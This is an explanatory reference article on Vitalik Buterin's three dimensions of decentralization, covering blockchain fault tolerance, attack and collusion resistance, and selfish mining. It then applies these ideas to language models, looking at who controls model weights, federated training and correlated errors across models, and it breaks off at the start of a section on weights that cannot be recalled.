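# Vitalik Buterin's three dimensions of decentralization and their uses

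## The three kinds of decentralization in Buterin's 2017 essay

In computing, decentralization means spreading a system's machinery, or control over it, across many places or people. The word matters most to people who build blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep in agreement with no single operator. Bitcoin, running since January 2009, uses a blockchain to track a currency. Ethereum, running since 2015, uses one to track a currency and run programs. Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-Canadian programmer who co-founded *Bitcoin Magazine* in 2011, wrote the paper that proposed Ethereum in late 2013, when he was nineteen. On 6 February 2017, he published "The Meaning of Decentralization" on the blogging site Medium.

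By then, "centralized" had become the standard criticism that rival projects made of each other. A blockchain is slower and more expensive than an ordinary database, and the usual justification for using one is that nobody is in charge of it. Showing that somebody is in charge of a competitor's chain therefore implies that the chain has no reason to exist. In *Proof of Stake*, the 2022 collection that reprints the essay, Buterin complained that people treated the charge as decisive without agreeing on what it meant. His example was a diagram that Paul Baran drew in 1964 for a RAND Corporation memo on communication networks. It shows a star with every point tied to one hub ("centralized"), several linked hubs ("decentralized") and a mesh with no hubs ("distributed"). One answer on the question site Quora roughly repeated the diagram. Another said that "distributed" refers to where the processing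 happens and "decentralized" to who controls it. The top answer on a question site for Ethereum had a similar diagram with "decentralized" and "distributed" swapped.

A node is a computer that takes part in a blockchain network, and client software is the program it runs to do so. New entries join the blockchain in batches called blocks, and the network needs a rule for who may add the next one. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, computers race through calculations whose only purpose is to use electricity. The people who run these computers are called miners, and those with more computing power get to add more blocks. Under proof of stake, validators put down coins as a deposit, which they can lose if they cheat. Ethereum used proof of work when Buterin wrote and switched to proof of stake in September 2022. Anyone with most of the mining power can rewrite recent entries and so spend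 the same coins twice. This is called a 51% attack, though any share above half is enough, as Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2025), a review of ways to measure decentralization. A hard fork is a change to the rules that old client software will not accept. If some users adopt it and others refuse, the blockchain splits in two.

### Three questions and a cut

When people call software decentralized, Buterin argued, they may have any of three properties in mind, each a matter of degree:

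- Architectural decentralization: how many physical computers does the system consist of, and how many of them can break down at once without stopping it?
- Political decentralization: how many people or organizations ultimately control those computers?
- Logical decentralization: do the system's interface and data look like one single object, or like a swarm of separate ones?

Buterin's rule of thumb for logical decentralization is to imagine cutting the system in half, including both users and providers, and see whether both halves would keep working fully as independent units. Political decentralization depends on who "ultimately" controls the machines, so ten thousand machines in forty countries have one controller if a single company can tell them all what to do.

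Buterin then sorted some familiar things along the three axes, with the warning that many of the placements were "very rough and highly debatable".

| System | Architectural | Political | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation | centralized: one head office | centralized: one chief executive | centralized |
| Civil law | partly decentralized: many courts with discretion | centralized: one law-making body | centralized |
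| Common law | more decentralized than civil law | decentralized: precedent from many judges | centralized |
| English | decentralized: needs no central infrastructure | decentralized: nobody controls the grammar | decentralized |
| Esperanto | as English | one inventor at first, no authority now | decentralized |
| BitTorrent | decentralized | decentralized | decentralized |
| Content delivery network | decentralized | centralized: one company | decentralized |
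| Blockchain | decentralized: no central point of failure | decentralized: no one controls it | centralized: one agreed state |

BitTorrent lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. A content delivery network is a group of servers that store copies of websites close to their readers. Some cells in the table are based only on a comparison. All Buterin wrote about BitTorrent, for instance, is that it is logically decentralized in the way English is.

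Several placements are doubtful. Whether common law is logically centralized depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. It looks centralized within one country, where a supreme court's ruling binds everybody, but American and English courts both kept deciding cases from a shared stock of precedent after they split in 1776. A content delivery network may also fail the test of being cut in half, because servers could still hand out the copies they already had but would get no updates from websites in the other half.

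The political entry for blockchains is the least certain, because "no one controls it" is a goal that only some chains meet. Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Decentralization*, interviewed seven people who run blockchain nodes and collected 35 survey responses, 14 of them incomplete, mainly from Cosmos, a family of proof-of-stake networks. They concluded that many of the chains discussed have a central authority in practice, typically a foundation that holds a large share of the coins and lends its voting weight to the validators it favours. The sample is small and self-selected, but the participants are insiders with little reason to disparage their own networks.

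### The case for a single record, and Benet's case against

A blockchain is logically centralized because everyone who uses it must accept the same account of who owns what. If a broken cable divides Bitcoin in two, miners on both sides will keep adding blocks, so both halves pass the cut-in-half test in the crude sense that they still work. But Alice can now pay Bob on one side and pay Carol with the same coin on the other. When the cable is repaired, nodes adopt the chain with more work behind it, and one of the two payments is discarded. If English speakers are separated for a long time, they end up with two dialects, but nobody loses anything. The test therefore works best with the added condition, which Buterin did not spell out, that the halves have nothing to reconcile when they reconnect.

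Buterin thought logical centralization was arguably good in many cases. It is what people praise when they praise a blockchain for the convenience of "one central database". He named one dissenter, Juan Benet, who designed IPFS, a system for storing and fetching files without central servers. Benet (2014), in *IPFS*, compared the system to a single BitTorrent swarm exchanging objects within one Git repository (Git is a tool programmers use to track versions of their files). According to Buterin, Benet would push for logical decentralization wherever possible, because logically decentralized systems tend to survive a split in the network and work well where connections are poor. The web version of the essay, FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, also points to an article in favour of logical decentralization from Scuttlebot, a peer-to-peer software project.

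Y Combinator's *IPFS, CoinList, and the Filecoin ICO with Juan Benet and Dalton Caldwell* (2017), an interview that Benet gave four months after the essay, makes clearer how far "wherever possible" reaches. A name that works on a billboard has to mean the same thing to every passer-by, so the whole world must agree on it, through either a hierarchy like the internet's domain names or a blockchain. A name like "Jeremy", which refers to different people for different speakers, needs no such agreement. Neither does a hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, since anyone who holds the file can check it alone. Benet complained that engineers use global names in many places where a hash would do, and so require worldwide agreement unnecessarily. He therefore disagrees with Buterin less than it first seems, because coins need a single answer about who owns them and most files do not.

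### How the axes pull on one another

Buterin called the three axes "quite independent of each other" but described several ways in which they are related. Architectural centralization often leads to political centralization, since whoever owns the one machine can switch it off or change what it does. He gave two exceptions. Legislators meet in a single chamber, but the people who maintain it gain no real power over the votes. An online community may use one forum for convenience, with a shared understanding that everyone will leave if the owners abuse their position. (The essay introduces the forum as a case of "architectural but not political decentralization", but the last word should be "centralization" for the example to make sense.) In both cases the owner of the central place has little leverage because the users could move. The forum example is weaker because the threat to leave depends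 on the users' ability to find one another again elsewhere. Buterin seems to have recognized this, since he thought such an understanding was most likely in communities that had already formed in revolt against censorship on another forum.

Logical centralization makes the other two kinds of decentralization harder. Architecturally, thousands of computers can agree on one record, as they do in working blockchains, but this is harder than keeping BitTorrent running, where no two users need to agree on anything. Politically, people who share a single record cannot settle a dispute by each keeping their own version, the way English speakers can go on using a word differently when they disagree about it. Ethereum's users had faced this problem in June 2016, though the example is not in the essay. A hacker drained The DAO, an early investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and the community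 had to decide for everybody whether to undo the theft with a hard fork.

The essay's examples suggest another dependence between the axes. Three axes with two ends each give eight combinations, and the essay has examples of about six, if the forum counts as logically centralized. The two missing combinations both pair architectural centralization with logical decentralization. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a system on one machine is difficult to cut in half and leave running.

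### Should the word cover only power?

Yahya (2018), in *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, argued for keeping only the political sense of decentralization. Computer science already has "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for systems that run on many machines, he wrote, and "unified" describes a blockchain's data better than "centralized" does. He argued that people who call a network too centralized fear a concentration of power. He defined decentralization as the degree to which control lies with a base of people that is large, independent of one another and representative of everyone in the network. He split power over a network into four kinds. Gatekeepers decide who may take part. Enforcers, such as miners and validators, run the code that applies the rules, and architects can change those rules. Profiteers gain from the rules, for instance through a large holding of coins. Someone with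 one kind of power can usually use it to get the others, so Yahya counted a network as decentralized only if all four kinds are. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in the field, and his article is partly a plea to save a word on which much of the field's appeal depends.

The split into four fills a gap in Buterin's definition. His political question asks who controls the computers, and those people are mostly enforcers. A chain with ten thousand independent validators and a single team writing all the client software would therefore count as politically decentralized under the question as worded. Buterin did worry about a corrupted development team later in the essay, but his definition has no obvious place for one. Yahya's requirement that the powerful be "representative" is less helpful, because it makes a network centralized whenever its many independent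 miners want something its users do not, even though that conflict of interest has nothing to do with how concentrated the power is.

People with no financial stake also support the narrow sense. Lynham and Goodell start from the definition of the International Organization for Standardization, whose 2024 vocabulary uses "decentralized" only for a distributed system in which control is spread among the participating persons or organizations. Their interviews, however, support Buterin's description of how people talk. Node operators defined decentralization mainly as the absence of central control, but when they tried to quantify it, they mentioned hardware and geography first. Lynham and Goodell reduced the answers to "network topology" and "governance topology", which are close to the architectural and political axes, though they don't make that comparison themselves. Nothing in the answers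 corresponds to the logical axis.

In Buterin's defense, he was sorting out existing confusion, which new terms alone would not remove. "Fault tolerant" is also a poor synonym for architecturally decentralized, since a thousand machines running the same faulty program will all fail together. Yahya has the better case on the logical axis. "Unified" is clearer than "centralized", and blockchain advocates who used it would not have to explain why their product counts as centralized. Whichever word is used, the distinction is still needed to explain why a blockchain is harder to run than BitTorrent.

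### Putting a number on control

Buterin's political question begins with "how many", but the number of participants is a poor measure of how power is distributed when one participant out of a thousand holds most of it. Later in 2017, Srinivasan and Lee proposed a measure in *Quantifying Decentralization* that accounts for each participant's share. Their Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, is the smallest number of parties who together hold a majority. If the shares *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, … are ordered from largest to smallest, the coefficient is the smallest *k* for which *s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ > 0.5.

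For example, seven mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing power) might produce 28, 19, 14, 13, 12, 8 and 6 percent of the blocks. The two largest together have 47 percent, and the third brings the total to 61, so the coefficient is 3. If one company owns the pools with 28 and 14 percent, the coefficient drops to 2, although the machines stay where they are. If every miner inside the pools is counted separately, it may rise into the hundreds. Ovezik and colleagues treat the choice of what to count as one entity as a contestable step that comes before any formula. Most of the studies they reviewed did not try to link resources with the same owner, and so probably overstated decentralization. They also found that in proof-of-work chains the number of participants and the evenness of their shares vary separately, which is another reason to distrust a count of participants.

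Srinivasan and Lee computed the coefficient for six parts of each network: mining, client software, developers, exchanges, the countries where nodes are, and coin ownership. They used the lowest result as the network's overall score, reasoning that an attacker needs to capture only one essential part. Two developers accounted for more than half of the recorded changes to geth, Ethereum's main client program, so Ethereum scored 2 for developers. It scored 1 for client software because 76 percent of its clients ran geth. One program also dominated Bitcoin, so both networks scored 1 overall. Srinivasan and Lee conceded that the score depends on which parts one considers essential. They noted that if "founder and spokesman" counted as a part, Ethereum would score 1 on it because of Buterin.

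*Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, a reply by the Bitcoin writer Harding, objected that the inputs are mostly self-reported and easy to fake. Miners sign their blocks only by choice, and in the healthiest network they would be small and anonymous, so nobody could compute the score. The measure also ignores miners with well under half of the power, who can still reverse a recent payment at some cost. Harding also disputed that a second popular client program would be an improvement, since a tiny difference between two programs could accidentally split the record. This last objection again follows from logical centralization, because variety is a hazard when everyone must hold the same record.

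Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026), in *Defining Decentralization*, say such scores measure concentration, not decentralization. They argue that existing definitions depend on unstated context, are tied to one technology, or confuse decentralization with distribution. They do not discuss Buterin's essay. They propose stating explicitly what is being spread out (the "subject", such as the right to order blocks) and how centers are counted (the "anchor", such as ownership or authority). They write λ for the number of computers where the subject sits and μ for the number of separate owners or authorities behind those computers. The subject is distributed if λ is more than 1, and decentralized with respect to the anchor if μ is more than 1. If four computers under four independent authorities order the blocks, both numbers are 4. If one authority controls all four computers, λ is still 4 but μ is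 1, so the ordering of blocks is both distributed and centralized.

They add two scores between 0 and 1 for how well the arrangement holds together, both set to 0 wherever μ is 1. Void Tolerance concerns the loss of computers and, at the default weighting, equals exp(−*r*²*g*/*n*), where *n* is the number of computers in the network, *r* is the number of the subject's computers whose removal would cut off part of the network, and *g* is the size of the largest part cut off. Imperviousness concerns the loss of links and equals exp(1 − (λ/*n*)^(−1/*e*)), where *e* is the smallest number of links that must fail to isolate one of the subject's computers. Their example has seven computers. Four form a core in which each is linked to all the others, one is attached to a core member, and the other two form a chain attached to a different core member. If the four in the core order the blocks under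 separate authorities, then *r* = 2, *g* = 2 and *e* = 3, so Void Tolerance is about 0.32 and Imperviousness about 0.81.

The same example shows a weakness in the formulas. When only the core four store the ledger, its Void Tolerance is also 0.32. When all seven store it, the score falls to 0.08, although extra copies cannot make a record easier to lose. Imperviousness rises to 1, the maximum, even though the computer at the end of the chain is still connected by only one link. Szeląg and colleagues say that they devised the two formulas for this purpose and that others could replace them, so the weakness does limited damage to their definition.

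The definition arguably restates much of what Buterin had put in plain words nine years earlier. λ is close to his architectural axis, and μ, counted by authority, is close to his political one. Szeląg and colleagues add the requirement to name the subject, so that "this blockchain is politically decentralized" has to become a checkable claim about something specific, such as the ordering of blocks or the writing of rules. They leave out the logical axis, so seven linked computers make the same graph whether they hold seven copies of one ledger or seven unrelated files. They also concede that their method cannot detect hidden common control. It treats every computer as independently controlled unless the analyst declares otherwise, so someone still has to find out who the owners are.

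## Fault tolerance, attack resistance and collusion resistance

How much decentralization a system needs, and which kind, depends on what might go wrong with it. Buterin argued that decentralized systems should be less likely to fail by accident (fault tolerance), more expensive to destroy or manipulate (attack resistance), and harder for some participants to exploit by acting together at the expense of the rest (collusion resistance). All three arguments assume that the parts of the system are independent, but each relies on a different kind of independence.

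### Fault tolerance

Buterin compares the chance of one computer failing with the chance of five out of ten failing at the same time, but he gives no numbers. If each computer has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given week and the failures are independent, the chance that at least five of the ten fail is the sum of C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10−*k*) for *k* from 5 to 10. This is about 0.16 percent, or about a sixtieth of the risk with one computer.

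If there is also a 1 percent chance of an event that stops all ten together, such as a bug in a program they all run, the risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0016, or about 1.2 percent, seven times as high. Adding more computers barely helps. With twenty, the chance that half of them fail independently is below one in 100,000, but the total risk is still 1 percent.

Engineers call this common mode failure. Buterin's example was an aircraft with four engines from the same factory, where one rogue employee put the same fault into all of them. He listed six ways in which a blockchain could have the same problem:

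- Every node runs the same client software, and it has a bug.
- Every node runs the same client software, and its developers become corrupt.
- The researchers who propose changes to the rules become corrupt.
- A government seizes the mining farms in its country, which hold 70 percent of the miners.
- One company makes most of the mining hardware, and someone bribes or forces it to build in a way to shut the machines down.
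- One exchange holds 70 percent of the coins that validators have deposited.

Most of these are deliberate acts. A government that seizes mining farms is attacking the network, so the list concerns attack resistance as much as fault tolerance. Buterin's remedies also cover both. He wanted several competing client programs, developers and researchers who work for different employers, and wider technical knowledge so that more people can criticize bad proposals. He also wanted mining algorithms that resist centralization or, ideally, proof of stake, which needs no special hardware. He concluded that simple fault tolerance calls for architectural decentralization, and that protecting the community that maintains the software calls for political decentralization too.

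Ethereum has since tested the advice about competing programs. Each node now runs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which helps the network agree on blocks. Several teams write competing versions of each. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the deposited coins have voted for it. If a consensus client used by validators with more than a third of the coins fails, blocks stop becoming final until it recovers. A bug in one used by validators with more than two thirds could make an invalid chain final.

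On 4 December 2025, nearly every node running Prysm, a popular consensus client, ran out of computing resources. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* traces the fault to votes from nodes that had probably fallen out of sync with the network. To check each of these votes, Prysm rebuilt an earlier state of the blockchain by replaying old blocks, and some nodes attempted this more than 700 times at once. Over about four and a half hours, 248 of 1,344 scheduled blocks (18.5 percent) never appeared, and voting participation fell as low as 75 percent. Validators missed about 382 ether in rewards, worth more than $1 million according to BeInCrypto's *Prysm Bug Cost Ethereum Validators Over $1 Million After Fusaka Upgrade* (2025). About an hour after the first reports, the developers told users to turn on an existing option in the program, and the network recovered.

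The developers said users noticed little because of client diversity, and the figures support this, since 75 percent is above the two thirds needed for finality. But the margin was small. Prysm had about 31 percent of the network that October, just under the one-third limit, according to *Client diversity* (2025), a page on Ethereum's website.

In May 2023, Ethereum stopped finalizing blocks for about 25 minutes one day and about an hour the next, even though it had several clients. Votes that referred to old blocks had overloaded both Prysm and Teku, which were built by different teams. Prysm had about 33 percent of the network, but participation fell to 31 percent at the worst point. Lighthouse, another client, discarded those votes and kept running. Prysm's developers conceded that this was the better choice on the day, but said it would have caused trouble in a real network split, the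 emergency they had designed for. Differences in the clients' design therefore mattered more than the number of clients.

Ethereum's record on client diversity is mixed. The execution client geth, already dominant in 2017, was used by 84 percent of validators in January 2024, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. The bug in Nethermind, another execution client, took 8 percent of validators offline for a few hours. The same bug in geth would have stopped blocks from becoming final. By October 2025, geth's share was 41 percent and Nethermind's was 38 percent, according to *Client diversity*.

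Consensus clients have moved the other way. Prysm's developers cited an estimate that Lighthouse may have had more than 56 percent of the network after the December 2025 outage. The true figure may be lower. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, based on validators who used one block-delivery service, found that those running only Lighthouse made up about 45 percent of the sample that month. At either share, a Lighthouse failure like Prysm's would have halted finality.

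Some operators now spread the risk themselves by running several clients. According to LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production*, RockLogic, a company that runs validators, uses five execution clients and six consensus clients side by side (LambdaClass makes one of the five execution clients). This adds no owners, and it would protect against bugs even if the number of computers stayed the same, so neither the political nor the architectural axis, as Buterin worded them, measures this protection.

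### Attack resistance

Buterin argued that a centralized system often has a sensitive point that costs far less to attack than the whole system is worth. He also described a case in which decentralization makes no difference. If validators are certain to lose $50 million in deposits for carrying out a 51% attack, the total loss is the same whether one company holds the whole deposit or a hundred companies hold $500,000 each. Anyone who wanted to bribe them would have to offer the same total in either case.

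Buterin added that centralization may increase this kind of security, for game-theoretic reasons he didn't explain. His later argument about vote selling suggests one. An attack would probably lower the price of the coin. Someone who owned all the deposited coins would bear the full loss on them, while someone who owned 1 percent would bear only a hundredth of it and might accept a small bribe at the other owners' expense.

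The calculation assumes that attackers can only use money. Someone who faces a death threat will not care much about losing $50 million. If ten people share the deposit, the attacker has to threaten all ten at the same time. Political decentralization matters when coercion is possible, although ten people in one country may still be vulnerable to a single government. Architectural decentralization helps against milder attacks, such as flooding particular nodes with traffic.

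Buterin also thought that attackers generally have an advantage over defenders, and that smaller targets reduce it. In an invented example, a building that costs $10 million to build might cost $100,000 to destroy, while one that costs $1 million might cost $30,000. Destroying ten of the smaller buildings would then cost $300,000, three times as much for the same total value. These figures imply that the cost of destruction grows roughly with the square root of the building's value. If that held at smaller sizes, a hundred buildings worth $100,000 each would cost about $900,000 to destroy, which is still only 9 cents for each dollar of damage.

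The example depends on the attacker having to start again at each building, which is often not the case with software. Suppose that finding a flaw in a program costs $100,000 and using it costs $100 each time. Attacking one large system costs $100,100, and attacking ten small systems that run the same program costs $101,000, so splitting the system up adds almost no protection. If each of the ten ran a different program with its own flaw, the attacker would spend about $1 million.

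Shared cryptography creates this problem for applications that otherwise have little in common. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, a mathematical curve used by Tornado Cash and other privacy applications, is vulnerable to attacks from today's computers. It said the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets were safe, according to Abrams's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026). The same day, Buterin wrote that a different curve, which Ethereum's validators use to sign blocks, was "maybe within nation-state reach, in any case no longer comfortably safe". He was relying on unverified rumours, according to Halvorsen's *Buterin* (2026), but Ethereum's developers had already reworked their plans to move towards a different type of cryptography. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) reported that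 they had not yet settled on a replacement or a deadline. Running several clients does not help here, because they all have to accept the same signatures to keep a single record.

Decentralization can also make some attacks easier. *Decentralisation in the blockchain space*, a scholarly glossary, notes that distributed systems typically tolerate the failure of 30 to 50 percent of their nodes, but that naive decentralization can give attackers more ways in and put privacy at risk. For example, keeping copies of a secret on ten computers protects it from being lost, but if each computer has an independent 10 percent chance of a break-in, the chance that the secret gets out is about 65 percent.

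Buterin argued that to resist attacks, development teams should be spread out, including geographically, and blockchains should prefer proof of stake, because coins are easier to hide than mining hardware. The argument for proof of stake is less convincing when owners leave their coins at an exchange, as in his own example of one exchange holding 70 percent of the coins.

### Collusion resistance

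Buterin wrote in 2017 that perhaps the only valid definition of collusion is "coordination that we don't like". People can recognize coordination and dislike it without already having the idea of collusion, so the definition isn't strictly circular. But it makes "collusion is bad" true by definition and leaves "we" undefined. If miners agree to block a change that most developers want, each side can accuse the other of collusion, and the definition provides no way to decide which is right.

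Buterin improved on this in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), which defines coordination as the ability of large groups to work together for their common interest. In that essay, collusion happens when part of a group cooperates in a way that badly harms the people outside it and leaves the world worse off overall, as in vote buying and price fixing. In a later piece quoted in *Vitalik Buterin on Nathan Schneider on the limits*, he observed that if only two people existed, more coordination between them could only be good, and that the danger begins with a third. With this definition, people can at least investigate who was left out and what they lost, but whether the world is worse off remains a matter of judgement. A strike harms customers, for instance, and people disagree about whether that makes it collusion.

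The same essay explains why collusion is hard to detect. Three sellers acting independently might charge between $5 and $10 for a product, depending on their costs. If they collude, they might charge between $8 and $13. A price of $8.75 is possible in both cases, so a law against high prices would punish honest sellers with high costs. Buterin concluded that the law has to target the agreement between the sellers.

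Blockchains are exposed to collusion because arguments for their safety often rely on what Buterin called the uncoordinated choice model, which assumes many small actors who decide independently. *I'm Shocked, Shocked To Find Collusion Going On* (2018), a blog post that discussed this passage, stated that the system isn't secure if enough participants collude. Buterin doubted that the model's assumption was realistic when people controlling 90 percent of Bitcoin's mining power could appear together at one conference. Counting them as separate owners on the political axis would not show that they could coordinate.

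### Selfish mining and the one-third threshold

Buterin's example of what a large miner could do was selfish mining, which he said becomes profitable above a third of the mining power. A miner who finds a block normally publishes it at once so others can build on it. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) describes a pool that keeps its blocks secret while everyone else wastes effort on an older chain. If the pool gets at least two blocks ahead, it waits until the others have nearly caught up and then publishes its longer chain, which makes their recent blocks worthless. If it is one block ahead when the others find a block, it publishes its own immediately and the two compete. The pool wastes some work too, but the others waste proportionally more. By the paper's formula, a pool with 40 percent of the computing power gets about 48 percent of the accepted blocks, even if no other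 miner chooses its block in a tie.

The strategy beats honest mining when the pool's share of the mining power, α, is greater than (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), where γ is the proportion of other miners who build on the pool's block in a tie. The threshold is one third if γ is 0 and a quarter if γ is ½, and it approaches zero as γ approaches 1. Buterin's essay gives the threshold as one third. Pools above that size can always profit, but smaller pools often can too. Eyal and Sirer thought γ could be close to 1 in Bitcoin at the time, because a pool could scatter fake nodes around the network to spread its block first. They proposed that miners choose at random between tied chains, which would set γ at ½.

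*Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) then computed the best strategies a selfish miner could use. It found that under the proposed fix the threshold is 23.21 percent, slightly below a quarter. Buterin used this figure in his 2019 essay "On Collusion", where he called proof of work safe from collusion until a single actor has about 23.21 percent of the mining power. He did not mention that the figure assumes miners have adopted the random choice between ties and blocks spread instantly. Sapirshtein and colleagues showed that with any delay, a miner of any size can gain by sometimes breaking the rules. Their proof uses two long chains that are almost level, which a small miner would rarely encounter, so the gain might be tiny.

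Eyal and Sirer expected miners to join a profitable selfish pool until it had a majority, and reported that some pools already had more than a quarter of the mining power. Two years later, Sapirshtein and colleagues wrote that nobody had observed the attack on Bitcoin. They thought this was partly because an attacker has to be large and well connected. A selfish pool can also hide what it is doing, so the lack of observed attacks is weak evidence that nobody tried.

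### Coordinating repairs but not attacks

A community that cannot coordinate at all cannot repair its software either. People praised Ethereum's community for agreeing on and releasing a hard fork within six days to stop attacks that were clogging the network. The same speed would be dangerous in miners who wanted to mount 51% attacks. Buterin considered three answers to this paradox in 2017:

- Build protocols that can withstand collusion, without trying to prevent it. This was a large part of his plan for proof of stake, but he thought it insufficient alone because economic penalties do not deal with faults or coercion.
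- Allow enough coordination for improvements but too little for attacks. He thought this difficult to design, though it sometimes happens by accident. Bitcoin's developers mostly spoke English and its miners mostly Chinese, which slowed agreement between them and made it less likely that both would make the same mistake.
- Make good coordination easier and bad coordination harder. He saw this mainly as a social problem. It would take clear norms, loyalty to the whole community, and contact between miners, developers and users, so that no group came to see itself as a class with its own interests to defend.

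Buterin concluded that collusion resistance was perhaps the hardest of the three goals, and that the best solution might be to rely on users, the one group sure to be fairly decentralized.

"On Collusion" explained the difficulty more generally. In a majority game, any group with more than half of the players can seize a fixed prize and divide it. Suppose A, B and C start with a third each. A and B can exclude C and take half each. C can then offer A two thirds and keep one third, which leaves B with nothing, and B can then make C the same offer. No division is stable, because the holdings of the three possible pairs always add up to twice the prize, so at least one pair has no more than two thirds of it and would gain by taking everything.

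Buterin also showed why adding participants may not help. Suppose a fund rewards a blogger whose work benefits ten thousand readers. Each reader can take an action that gives the blogger a dollar, which must cost the reader much less than a dollar, or few would bother. An attacker can drain the fund by creating ten thousand fake readers. If the fund checks that readers are real people, the attacker can bribe real people with a cent each to take the same action. A scheme that helps scattered people work together therefore also helps people who are already organized, unless it has further safeguards.

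One solution is to use only schemes in which people gain nothing from fake identities or bribes, such as markets and security deposits, but Buterin thought that these could not handle public goods in general. The alternative is a form of identity that people cannot reliably sell. For example, voters could secretly replace the key that identifies them, so a buyer could not know whether a purchased key still worked. This would reduce collusion but not end it, because friends could still vote together in the same room.

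In his 2020 essay, Buterin was more optimistic about the existing barriers to collusion. Companies planning an attack may have moral qualms or disagree over how to share the gains, and any company or employee may expose the plan. Buterin argued that this is why Ethereum's miners could easily agree to raise the limit on computation per block but could not so easily agree to attack the chain. This partly answers the 2017 paradox, because the same people find a harmful plan harder to coordinate than a harmless one. The barriers should be weaker, though, when participants disagree about whether a plan is harmful.

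When collusion succeeds anyway, Buterin proposed that the victims should coordinate in return. They can start a fork, a copy of the system that keeps most of the rules but removes the attackers' power over it. Copying open-source software is easy, but getting everyone who objects to move to the same copy is hard. It may be especially hard for the users he had wanted to rely on in 2017 because they were so dispersed.

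## Applying the three kinds to AI systems and to the concentration of power

Buterin's 2017 essay classifies companies, languages and blockchains but no AI systems, so the placements below are this reference's own. They cover language models, which are programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks on computers. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers set by training on large amounts of data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

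### Four systems on the three axes

| System | Architectural | Political | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model that one company serves from many data centres | decentralized | centralized: one company | mostly decentralized: each copy can answer alone |
| Open-weight model that many users run | decentralized | decentralized for running it, centralized for training it | decentralized: copies need no contact |
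| Model in training on computers with different owners | decentralized, unless one server combines the results | depends on who sets the rules and runs any central server | centralized: everyone must end up with the same weights |
| Similar models from several rival companies | decentralized | partly decentralized: a few companies | decentralized: each service works without the others |

The closed model resembles the content delivery network in Buterin's table. If a broken cable separated half of the data centres from the rest, both halves could keep answering questions with the weights they had, although new versions would reach only one of them. But users see the model as a single object, so Buterin's question about the interface and his cut-in-half test give different answers. Neither answer has much to do with who controls the model, because the company can change the model's behaviour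 or withdraw it for everyone on the same day, however many data centres it runs in.

The open-weight model needs two political entries because running a model and making one are separate activities. A user who has the weights can keep running them whatever the developer later decides, but the developer made the choices that went into them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) before releasing the weights. Everyone who downloaded the model therefore started with that reduced ability. Users can retrain a model to change its behavior, but few could afford to make one like it from scratch. Most people also have to use the model through a company that hosts it, because running it takes so much memory. The previous version, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion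 weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

Federated learning is the usual way to train a model on computers with different owners. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. Researchers widely call this decentralized because the data stay with the participants, but Szeląg and colleagues point out that everyone depends on the one server for coordination and trust. Without a server, participants could exchange their changes directly. A network split would then leave two different models, and the participants would have to find a way to combine them or discard one, much as a blockchain discards one of two competing histories. This problem ends with training, since the finished weights can be copied as easily as any others.

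When several companies compete, customers can leave one for another, which limits what each company can do to them. But two companies may rent the same data centres or train on much the same text, and counting owners would not reveal this.

The label "decentralized AI" could reasonably apply to any of these systems, so a buyer would need to ask who can switch the machines off and who can change the weights. One party may control thousands of machines, and thousands of independent users may depend on a single developer to train their model.

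### Models that make the same mistakes

Running a model in ten data centres protects the service against a fire in one of them, but all ten copies share the same blind spots. Using models from different companies should help, as having several client programs helps Ethereum. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong answer.

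On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. The actual average was 60 percent. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which puts chance agreement at 12.7 percent, and the actual average was 42.3 percent. A user might ask two models the same question and trust only an answer they share. When both models are wrong on HELM, their answers would differ two times in three if their mistakes were random, but at the measured rate they differ only 40 percent of the time.

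On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher if two models came from the same company, and about 8 points higher if they had the same basic architecture. But models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. On HELM, a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

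The comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues concede, so two students who had never met would also pick the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. The newest models in the study's hiring experiment date from 2024, and today's models may differ from one another more or less than those did.

In that experiment, 20 models rated 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used one model for the same job, 75 percent would get none. With a mix of 20 models, about 20 percent got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable. The firms hired the best people when each used a recent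 model from a different company. These models were more accurate than a random selection but also more alike, so the more varied selection led to worse hires. Having several suppliers therefore gives some protection against common mode failure, but less than one would expect from the number of companies.

### Weights that nobody can recall

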